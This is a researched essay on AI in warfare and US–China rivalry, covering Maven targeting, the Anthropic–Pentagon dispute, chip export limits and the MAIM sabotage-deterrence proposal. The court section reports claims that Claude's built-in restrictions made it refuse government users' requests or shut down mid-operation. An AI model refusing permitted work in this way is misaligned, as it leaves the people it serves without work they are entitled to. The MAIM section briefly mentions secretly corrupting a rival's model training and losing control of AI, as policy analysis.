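Hitting targets quickly also doesn't necessarily win a war. The United States dropped more bombs on Vietnam, Laos and Cambodia than it had in all of the Second World War, and still lost the Vietnam War. Listing targets faster helps if the enemy's strength lies in things that satellites can find and bombs can destroy, but it helps much less if the aim is to make a government give up a policy.

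Iran was also a much weaker opponent with no nuclear weapons, so the war can't show whether AI would give the United States an advantage over China or reduce a nuclear threat. Opponents with time to prepare can hide targets, and a Ukrainian drone developer told Air Force Times that automatic targeting catches less than half of them because the rest are camouflaged. The same article cited Pentagon data, published in 2024, showing that Maven identified about 60% of objects correctly, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's figure fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Maven has probably improved since then, but better object recognition would not have prevented the strike on the school, because the missiles hit the intended building, which the planners had misidentified.

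The political scientist Michael Horowitz argued in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) that AI is less like a weapon than like the combustion engine, a general-purpose technology with many military uses. How long the first user keeps an advantage therefore depends on how easily rivals can copy each use. Technology that companies develop for ordinary customers spreads quickly, so the lead is short, but it can last longer if only a military has the data and the need to develop the technology. Horowitz added that armed forces often have to reorganise themselves to benefit from a new technology, which fits Ding's point about adoption. Britain had only a short lead after it launched HMS *Dreadnought*, which outclassed every other battleship, in 1906. Germany launched its first ship of the same type about two years later.

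By Horowitz's reasoning, parts of Maven should be easy to copy. The language model is a commercial product, and the best Chinese open-weight models are only some months behind the American ones. A rival would need much longer to match the satellites, the trained officers and the years of intelligence on Iranian sites, but the United States had most of those advantages before it had Maven. In Iran, AI seems to have made an already dominant air force faster, which is a benefit but far from a decisive strategic advantage. Even that benefit depended on accurate intelligence, which was missing at Minab.

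### The quarrel over Claude

To gain military power from AI, a state also needs control over the companies that build it, and the US government quarrelled with Anthropic over this in early 2026. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives a detailed history of the dispute.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic let the department use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive hacking, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which the AI itself could choose a target and launch the attack. Only the contract enforced these limits. Lin found that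 Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude, and could not alter or switch off a model after delivery.

In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop all its limits and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human control, and that surveillance law was written before AI could learn what it now can about people. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk" or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Lin noted that these threats contradicted each other, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

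Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave departments such as Hegseth's six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth forbade all military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, including non-military business. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. His under secretary, Emil Michael, had just called Anthropic "hostile" in an official memorandum when he emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract on the morning of 4 March and wrote that "we are very close here".

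Hegseth had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. The courts reached opposite results.

| | Federal court in San Francisco | Appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who might sabotage or manipulate the system | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Ruling | for Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | for the department, 25 September 2026, by two judges to one |
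| Effect | cancelled this designation and blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors | let the department keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it |

The different wording explains part of the disagreement, because an American company that argues over a contract is more obviously "any person" than "an adversary". The judges also disagreed about why Hegseth acted. Lin concluded that he was punishing Anthropic for criticising the government. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority in Washington, replied that Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding and the department had hired it anyway. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes him as saying that the department acted against the company only when the contract talks failed. That chronology is good evidence that Anthropic's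 refusal to agree set off the dispute, but it does not explain the order that Lin blocked, in which Hegseth tried to cut the company off from customers unconnected with the military.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree to rehear it.

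### The company's power and the state's

The case for state control rests on democracy, since voters can remove a president but have no say in who runs Anthropic. The America First Policy Institute, in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argued that accountable officials must make decisions about war, and that a supplier able to withhold or alter vital technology creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage. Katsas shared this worry in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), noting that restrictions Anthropic had trained into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. He wrote of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" in the middle of an operation.

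The argument for Anthropic is that refusing to sell something is different from commanding an army. Lin agreed that the department was free to buy from someone else. She also found the safety concern less well supported than Katsas did. In the one refusal she examined, a health agency had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so only the department's distrust set Anthropic apart. At the hearing in May, Judge Karen Henderson, who later dissented in Washington, called Hegseth's decision a "spectacular overreach," according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic warned that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over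 contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

The state was stronger than the company in most respects, though it did not get the contract it wanted. Anthropic could easily afford to lose the agreement, which was worth at most $100 million a year, or about 0.2% of its annual revenue at the rate it reached by mid-2026. Losing customers who feared the government was a more serious risk, and Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures would cost it billions of dollars in 2026. It had no comparable threat to make, since one company's limits do not restrain a government for long if competitors will sell without them. Hegseth told Amodei that many other suppliers had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon on the day of the ban.

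After the government declared Anthropic a risk, officials still discussed working with the company on Mythos, its new model with unusual hacking ability, and the National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began using it. A state can bully a company and also need it, particularly when few companies build frontier models. Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, so nobody knows whether the US government could force a developer to hand over a model on the government's terms.

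### Who answers for a fast decision

A thousand strikes in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds. Many officers share the work, so each has longer than that to decide, but each also depends more on what others have entered in the system. When a strike goes wrong, the analyst can blame the database, its managers can blame understaffing, and the commander can say the software recommended the target. AP described the result at Minab as an "accountability vacuum" that leaves the victims' families without an answer.

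It is hard to say how much AI is to blame for this. Governments hid embarrassing mistakes long before they had AI, and nothing officials have said about Minab suggests that fear of a foreign rival's AI caused the haste or the secrecy. The war did make judges more reluctant to intervene. The appeals court refused in April to suspend the designation, citing the danger of "judicial management" of military technology during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic's lawyers still got the department's emails and memoranda into a public ruling within six months, while members of Congress could not get the report on the school.

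Anthropic's two limits would not have saved the school even if Hegseth had accepted them, because they prohibited attacks without human control, and by most accounts a human approved this one. A more routine rule could have helped, such as requiring someone to compare recent satellite images of every target with older ones before a strike, however long that took.

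## American limits on selling AI chips to China

Since October 2022, the United States has tried to hold back China's progress in AI by limiting which chips Chinese companies can buy, though it has several times changed how strict the limits are.

### Why chips

Research ideas and trained models are easy to copy, but chips are physical objects that officials can count, test and stop at a border. Few companies can make them. Nvidia, an American company, designs most AI chips, and TSMC, which manufactures nearly all the leading ones, needs ASML's machines. Because American technology is used to make these chips, the US government claims authority over many that never enter the United States.

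The number of chips also limits how large a model a developer can train. Researchers often estimate the computation that training requires as

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is the number of arithmetic operations, N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token (a word or part of a word), and D is the number of tokens in the training data. DeepSeek's V3 model, for example, uses 37 billion parameters per token, and the company trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek reported using 2,048 Nvidia chips for a total of 2.79 million chip-hours, or about 57 days. With half as many chips, the same training would have taken nearly four months.

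### The first limits and the chips designed around them

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, gave its reasons for the first limits in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). It accused China of using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and track its own citizens. It restricted civilian buyers too, because China tries to remove the barriers between its civilian and military industries. The Bureau mentioned China's ambition to lead the world in AI by 2030, but based its case on weapons and surveillance, not superintelligence.

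A chip needed a licence if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more and had a performance rating of at least 4,800. The rating is the number of trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, so a chip that performs 600 trillion 8-bit operations a second scores 4,800. Later rules call this rating total processing performance (TPP). The Bureau would review most applications with a presumption of refusal. It also restricted exports of chip-making equipment and barred Americans from helping advanced Chinese chip factories without a licence.

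Nvidia soon offered China the H800, which calculated as fast as the company's best chip but exchanged data at only 400 GB/s. It needed no licence because it met the condition for calculation speed but not the one for data exchange. In October 2023 the Bureau dropped the data-exchange condition and added a test of performance relative to a chip's size. The new rule took effect on 17 November and aimed at "closing loopholes", according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. Nvidia then designed the H20, with less than a sixth of the H800's performance rating. The H20 was too slow to be attractive for training models, but its fast memory made it good at running finished ones.

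The table compares five Nvidia chips, with ratings that follow from the company's published specifications.

| Chip | Rating (TPP) | Data exchange | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 GB/s | licence needed since 2022 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 GB/s | no licence needed until late 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 GB/s | no licence needed until April 2025 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 900 GB/s | case-by-case licences since January 2026 |
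| B200 | 36,000 | 1,800 GB/s | the Bureau presumes refusal |

The Biden administration also tried to control AI chip exports to the rest of the world. Its diffusion rule, announced in January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, would have required licences almost everywhere, with an exception for 18 allies and partners. It would also have covered the parameters of some advanced closed models. On 13 May, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule and would write another, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

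### Selling the H200

The Trump administration banned sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, reversed the ban in July, and in August agreed to let Nvidia sell the chip for 15% of the revenue. In December Trump offered China the much more powerful H200 for a 25% fee to the US government, JD Supra reported.

The Bureau carried this out in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). It would consider each application for chips with a rating below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. For each such chip, China could receive at most half the number that American customers had received. The exporter had to show that the sales would not delay American orders, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test samples. Because TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, testing brought the chips into the United States before they went to China,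 which let the American government collect its 25% as an import tariff.

The Bureau justified these sales by the need to maintain American "technological superiority", a goal that could equally have justified refusing them. The cap fits that goal because it leaves American customers with at least two H200s for every one in China, as well as the newer chips that China can't buy. The Bureau still gave a declared rival access to chips with more than three times the rating that Washington had considered dangerous in 2022. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* described "mixed signals", because members of Congress were trying to stop China from renting chips just as the administration made it easier for China to buy them.

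In July more Chinese companies had licences, but chip deliveries remained negligible, according to *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026). Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of H200-generation products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (AsiaOne, 2026). Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, announced on 17 November that shipments had stopped but did not explain why.

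Beijing was already restricting imports. Reuters reported in November that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports, although several internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each. These numbers are hard to reconcile with Nvidia's figure of $2.4 billion, which would buy about 90,000 H200s if each cost $27,000. That would cover the internet companies' purchases but not the chips in Hong Kong, so either Nvidia had not yet counted most of the stored chips as sold or the 600,000 estimate is too high.

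### Closing the rental market

A Chinese company that could not buy the best chips could still rent time on them in another country. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* listed "third-party computing" among the options that remained open to China. Buying chips through a foreign subsidiary was another possible route. On 31 May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed that sales to any company with a Chinese parent needed a licence, wherever the company was located. According to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), Chinese firms may have had 18 months to buy Nvidia's newest chips through foreign subsidiaries, though Trump administration officials disputed that the gap had ever existed.

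The Bureau restricted rental in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which it filed on 16 November and which took effect on publication three days later. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will supply a significant amount of computing power to companies from arms-embargoed countries, of which there are more than 20, including China. Under the official text, a 90-day period for getting licences applies only to data centres that were already serving such customers, although Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reported that it applied to companies with pending sales.

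"Significant" means a combined rating above 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). About 760 H200s reach that limit. DeepSeek's 2,048 chips had 2.7 times as much computing power, so a foreign data centre that rented a similar cluster to a Chinese company would now risk its own supply of chips. The company could still train a model like V3 on 760 chips in about five months. It might also rent smaller clusters from several unconnected data centres. This would make training difficult, because the chips must constantly exchange data, but it would be good enough for serving a finished model to customers.

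The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as the software that chooses videos for a social media feed. These systems can run on the same chips as a language model, so a data centre's operator has to know what customers are doing as well as who they are. Switching from an exempt use to a restricted one also requires a licence.

The Bureau added a separate licence requirement for chips going to Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil, where it saw a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Companies with American parents are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. The Bureau also threatened import restrictions and other penalties against countries that tolerate evasion. In the same document, it formally ended the diffusion rule, which had gone unenforced for 18 months.

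Smuggling and politics probably influenced the timing. Johnson reported that Megaspeed, a company under scrutiny in Washington, made $12 billion of deals for Nvidia chips, some of which may have ended up in China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned the week before in a scandal that CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* (2026) linked to growing concern about chips for rent in Southeast Asia. The administration was also divided over chip sales, according to the Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026). The Bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), unusually attributed the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council.

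The public can comment until 19 January 2027, two months after the rule took effect. The Bureau also imposed the 2022 limits and the H200 policy without consulting the public first. Skipping consultation reduces scrutiny, but a 2018 law allows it for export controls in general, so rivalry over AI did not create the shortcut.

### What China has lost

China has about a seventh as much compute as the United States, by Epoch AI's estimates, but its best models are not far behind. Epoch AI reported in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. At the end of 2026, the best Chinese models are still some months behind the best public American ones. These comparisons exclude models that companies in either country have not released.

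A seven-month lag is shorter than the difference in compute would suggest. If researchers learn each year to train the same model with a third as much compute as the year before, a developer with a seventh of its rival's compute should be about 21 months behind. Chinese developers may do better because they learn from American models and can rent or smuggle chips. American compute is also split between competing companies, which use much of it to serve customers.

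In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on its V3 model that came close to OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and programming. On 27 January Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value, as investors wondered whether developers would need so many chips. DeepSeek had put the cost of training V3 at $5.6 million, but that covered only renting chips for the final training run, not salaries, earlier experiments or the cost of buying a cluster.

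R1 is weaker evidence against the limits than it first appeared. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which Nvidia had designed to fall outside the 2022 rule, so its success revealed a gap in the rule but did not show what DeepSeek could have done without such chips. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in May 2025 that DeepSeek might become a closer competitor if it had "arbitrarily large amounts of compute".

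Nobody knows how many AI chips smugglers have brought into China. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand entered illegally in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000.

China is also making more of its own AI chips. The research firm TrendForce expected domestic chips to reach 50% of China's AI chip market in 2026, according to CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*. That share can rise simply because imports fall, so it does not show that Chinese factories have replaced all the chips China can no longer buy.

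### What a lead is for

Supporters of the limits make two main arguments. The first, made by Leopold Aschenbrenner, is that a lead gives American developers time to be careful. The second is that an authoritarian state should not be the first to control very powerful AI. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote in 2024 that AI should favour democracies over autocracies, and supported restrictions on chips and the equipment for making them. Mass surveillance in China makes the second argument a serious one even for people who doubt that superintelligence is near.

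The argument about safety depends on what American companies do with the extra time. If the best Chinese model is seven months behind, American developers could in theory all pause for seven months without falling behind China. But Anthropic could not assume that OpenAI or Google would pause with it, and a company two months ahead of its nearest American competitor could pause for only two months before that competitor caught up. The chip rules apply to exporters and foreign data centres, and do not require American developers to use the time for safety work.

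The technology analyst Paul Triolo thinks the limits help cause the race they are meant to help America win. In *A Costly Illusion of Control*, written for The Cairo Review in mid-2025, he described how researchers first proposed restricting compute to prevent anyone from misusing AI, and how Washington turned the idea against China. Talk of a decisive advantage then persuaded officials that whoever reached AGI first would win everything. Triolo calls the result a "self-fulfilling prophecy", because Beijing has more reason to believe it is in such a contest when it hears this talk and sees Washington cutting off its chips.

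Triolo is particularly worried about Taiwan. If Beijing thought American companies were close to building AGI with Taiwanese chips that China could not buy, it might take action against the island that it would not otherwise consider. China has more to lose from a war that destroys TSMC's factories if it can buy freely from them. Triolo also expects the limits to push American companies towards secrecy and to prevent cooperation on AI safety, since no worldwide rules can work without China. He quotes Amodei's 2017 warning that a race between the two countries could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes".

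Triolo is less convincing about military use. He points out that the leading Chinese developers are civilian companies, and he sees no evidence that firms linked to the military would trust sensitive data to a foreign cloud service. But a civilian company could train a general model on rented chips and publish it, and the army could then run it on its own computers with its own data. Triolo's prediction about cooperation has also proved too pessimistic in at least one respect, since Trump went to Shenzhen to meet Xi Jinping the same week the November rule appeared.

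Technology companies have helped to spread the idea of a race, according to *When the chips are down* (April 2026) by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues. This supports Triolo's suspicion that the race is partly rhetoric, but it can't show how much that rhetoric influenced officials. Companies also want different policies from Washington. Anthropic has pressed for strict limits, which would weaken its Chinese competitors, while Nvidia wanted to sell chips to China. According to AsiaOne, Huang lobbied for months before the administration relaxed its policy on the H200, so the clearest case of a company changing the rules led to more trade with China.

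### A security dilemma?

If the limits created a security dilemma, China should have felt less safe and responded with measures of its own. Much of what it did fits that prediction. By May 2025 it had retaliated with restrictions on critical minerals and rare earths, which Western manufacturers need. The Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* argues that American restrictions accelerated Chinese investment in chips and may have cost American companies revenue that they would have spent on research. But China was already spending heavily on military and computing technology before October 2022, so the limits can at most explain why it moved faster.

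The H200 is a better test of whether Beijing was simply reacting to American pressure, because this time Washington loosened its limits. Beijing still discouraged Chinese companies from using American chips "unless absolutely necessary", CSIS reported, when a government reacting only to pressure should have let them buy. This could mean that China had decided on self-sufficiency regardless of what the United States did. More likely, Chinese officials had seen Washington ban the H20 and then permit it again within months, and did not want to depend on chips that Washington could cut off at any time. If so, the earlier limits damaged trust, and easing them was not enough to restore it.

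American policy also kept changing. On 9 November 2026 the Bureau suspended a separate rule for another two months, as it announced in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). That rule would have extended the Bureau's restrictions to affiliates of blacklisted companies. Ten days later the rule on rented chips took effect. Chinese officials could have found evidence in these decisions both that Washington wanted to trade with China and that it wanted to contain it.

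Both governments acted more like rivals in a long industrial contest than like states that expected AI to decide everything within a few years. If Chinese leaders had expected that, they would have taken every chip they could get. Instead, if the Reuters figure is right, they left almost 300 times as many chips in Hong Kong as DeepSeek had used to train V3, while Chinese companies were short of compute. They acted as if they would accept slower progress now to avoid depending on the United States later. American leaders probably wouldn't have allowed the sale of those chips in return for a 25% fee if they had thought AI would be decisive so soon.

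## A proposal to deter a bid for AI dominance by threatening sabotage

Some people in Washington wanted the government to act as if AI would soon be decisive. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted by Rendall and colleagues). The Manhattan Project was the secret wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs.

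Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in June 2024 for an American-led effort to build superintelligence. He expected it to give "a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons", and thought the free world's survival depended on staying ahead of China. Katzke and Futerman (2024) quote him in *The Manhattan Trap*. They found that this view was gaining influence, but that most of Washington still wanted only a general technological lead. A crash programme raises the question of what China would do while the United States ran it.

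### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang answered in *Superintelligence Strategy* that China would try to wreck the programme. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They described a standoff they called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). The name alludes to mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither side dared to launch nuclear weapons because the other would retaliate.

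Hendrycks and Khoja restated the reasoning in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). A state that alone had superintelligence could invent new weapons faster than anyone could copy them, and might even escape nuclear retaliation. It could promise not to attack, but nobody could hold it to the promise afterwards. If it lost control of its AI, other states would suffer too. Its rivals therefore have a reason to stop the project whether or not they expect it to succeed.

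Even a small lead might cause alarm. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has talked of AI doing a decade of research in a year. At that rate, a seven-month lead would equal almost six years of ordinary progress.

The threatened response is a series of increasingly serious attacks. A government would first spy on its rival's AI projects and might secretly corrupt the training of a model. If the rival carried on, the government could openly hack the data centres, then bomb them, and finally attack targets unrelated to AI. Each step gives the rival a chance to back down. Hendrycks and his co-authors expected neither side to bid for dominance under these conditions, because a side that did would lose its project. Over time, the two governments could replace some of the spying with agreed inspections.

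They claimed both that states will behave this way and that states should, as Wildeford and Delaney pointed out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. Someone could accept the first claim and still think the result is too dangerous to encourage.

### Seeing progress and agreeing on a line

Deterrence requires each side to know when the other has gone too far. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute listed seven conditions for successful deterrence and thought the proposal unlikely to meet them. His main objection was that it had no red line that was both clear and possible to monitor.

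AI improves in small steps, which are harder to recognize as a threat than a nuclear launch. If an American company automated half of its research one year, 60% the next and 70% the year after, China might find the result alarming without having seen any single step that seemed worth a war. Hendrycks suggested drawing the line at thousands of AI systems doing AI research with no human help. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of an intelligence explosion may already be visible in how much AI engineering now depends on coding agents. If so, rival governments already have to decide how much automation to tolerate.

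Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a threat can work without saying exactly what would trigger it. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have never defined "sufficiently", yet nobody has taken down the American power grid. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a national blackout is easy to recognise and no country causes one as part of its normal activities, while both governments want their companies to do AI research every day.

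Spies could help a government judge how far a rival's AI has advanced. Satellites can detect large data centres, and Hendrycks and Khoja say most AI companies have such lax security that a capable state could learn what happens inside them. But developers often cannot predict what their own next model will be able to do, and they can improve a model considerably after training it. A foreign government would have to make the same judgment from stolen documents. It could threaten sabotage unless the rival allowed inspections, but MIRI calls this circular, because the government would need the inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

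States might also have too little time to respond. Abecassis worried that fully automated research could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, although Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put it at months to years. Abecassis would set the red line much earlier, at chip factories or large concentrations of compute. These are easier to count, but limiting them would also delay many useful kinds of AI.

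### Whether sabotage would work

The best-known act of industrial cyber-sabotage is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged the centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium. According to MIRI, it probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. AI chips would be harder to destroy this way because they are spread across many sites and operators, who could cut the power once they noticed an attack. Corrupting a training run would delay the developer, who could restart from a saved copy. In war games that Abecassis watched, the United States and China sabotaged each other's AI projects, which usually slowed both down without stopping them. He admitted that the sample was small.

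Bombing has similar limits. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a 2025 commentary for the research organisation RAND, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr doubted that the threat was credible. Mazarr later argued in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

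The proposal is more convincing about hardware. Frontier developers need chips worth billions of dollars, and their data centres give off so much heat that they would be difficult to put underground. Hendrycks and Khoja also think a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. But much of that supply comes from Taiwan, so an attack on the supply could start the war that the threat was supposed to prevent.

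Even a fairly reliable threat might not deter a state that expected to gain enough. If success would be worth 100 times what the project costs, a government that cared only about the average result would go ahead unless it thought sabotage at least 99% likely to succeed. Real leaders may be more cautious. Another difficulty, according to Rehman and his co-authors, is that a state that gives up its project loses the same thing as one whose project a rival destroys, so it might as well try. The rival could give the state more to lose by threatening its cities or economy, but that would greatly increase the risk of war.

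Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined state. It could push developers towards less risky methods, make them spend money on protection, and reveal whether the other government was willing to negotiate. These would be real benefits, but they would only slow a bid for dominance, whereas the original proposal promised to deter one.

### Whether anyone would believe the threat

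The country that threatens sabotage also has to fear retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney point to the 2018 American nuclear policy review, which allowed for a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack. China's leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear war. Attacking a data centre also seems outrageous at present, while training a model seems normal. Hendrycks and Khoja expect that to change as officials understand the stakes, and note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

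Mutual assured destruction with nuclear weapons was fairly stable because each side could absorb a first strike and still retaliate, so neither had much reason to hurry. Mazarr observed that MAIM instead requires AI projects to remain easy to attack, which makes anything a country does to protect them look suspicious. If an American company improved its security to keep out criminals, China would lose sight of its research and might conclude that a bid for dominance had begun. Mazarr and his colleagues feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". This security dilemma also discourages protection against theft, even though such protection is valuable for other reasons.

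Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics are blaming MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would create. Rival governments would indeed be suspicious of each other without MAIM, but if both adopted a policy of sabotage, each would have more reason to prepare for an early attack and to expect one.

Mazarr would have the two countries promise not to attack each other's AI and then make their own harder to attack. David Frelinger and Karl Mueller proposed a similar approach in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026). Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, so that no single moment gives one side control over everything. If he is wrong, a well-protected project is what a rival would fear most.

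In December 2025, Oscar Delaney tried to quantify the dispute in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*. He gave a 70% chance that China would expect an American monopoly on superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If China did expect this, he gave a 60% chance that it would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three would happen. Lowering each estimate by only ten percentage points reduces the result to 15%.

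The first guess may be too high for now. Mazarr writes that, according to most reports, Chinese experts see the competition as gradual and do not think they are about to lose it. That fits Beijing's reluctance to take all the American chips it could get.

### When states attack early

The usual explanation for preventive attacks is a commitment problem, in which the rising state cannot commit to restraint once it is stronger. Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND developed a framework of the conditions that make such attacks more likely and applied it to AGI in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

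A simple calculation shows why beliefs matter so much. Leaving aside the other costs of an attack, a government that weighs only domination against nuclear war would strike if

p × q × D > r × W

Here p is the chance that the rival's AI would let it dominate, q is the chance that a strike would prevent this, D is the harm of domination, r is the chance that the strike would lead to nuclear war, and W is the harm of that war. Suppose nuclear war is twice as bad as domination, the strike has a 50% chance of working, and the risk of nuclear war is 10%. The government should attack only if it puts p above 40%. Sceptical officials put p far below that, but might quickly raise their estimate above 40% if they saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself.

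Clark noted in *Import AI 430* (2025) that people who advise governments may make war more likely if they convince officials that AI will be extremely powerful, but if advisers keep quiet, governments will be unprepared. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* suggests that uncertainty might strengthen the pressure to act early, or discourage leaders from taking a great risk over a danger they can't measure.

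Past cases offer limited guidance. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. A closer case is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States risked nuclear war to get Soviet missiles out of Cuba. Rendall and colleagues think a government might take that risk again to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. However, Washington had photographs of the missiles, and a state could not confirm a rival model's capabilities that way.

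### Whether AI could defeat nuclear deterrence

Much of the fear depends on whether AI could stop a nuclear power from retaliating. AI could search through sensor data for submarines and mobile missile launchers, which survive mainly by hiding. It might also help build a missile defence that lets nothing through, or help hack the systems that carry launch orders. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that merely suspecting a rival of having these abilities is enough to make a country keep its missiles ready for immediate launch, which makes an accidental war more likely.

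James Fearon doubts that any of this would be reliable enough. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, he argues that the defender can use decoys, move its weapons at random, disconnect its launch systems from outside networks and find other ways to deliver a bomb. The attacker can't test its plan in the real world, and has to succeed almost completely the first time. If an attacker had a 99% chance of destroying each of 300 warheads, independently of the others, it would have only about a 5% chance of destroying them all, and on average three would survive.

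The calculation is less reassuring if the failures are not independent. A new method of finding submarines might work against a whole fleet, and then 300 warheads would offer little more protection than ten. This is the best argument for worrying about a breakthrough, and also a reason for a nuclear power to keep several kinds of weapon. Rendall and his co-authors doubt that people can judge what a superintelligence could do, and compare the attempt to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. This doubt should make everyone less confident, including those who predict that AI will make nuclear weapons useless.

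Fearon is more worried that AGI could help individuals and small groups make biological or chemical weapons. Even if he is right about submarines, leaders act on what they believe, as Karl Mueller points out in the same collection. Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is the long period when neither side knows what the other has, so faster and more open development could be safer. Miles Brundage replies that speed itself leads competitors to neglect safety and security. Kreps's solution would also require rivals to be open with each other while racing, when they have the most to gain from secrecy.

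### Why winning the race might not help

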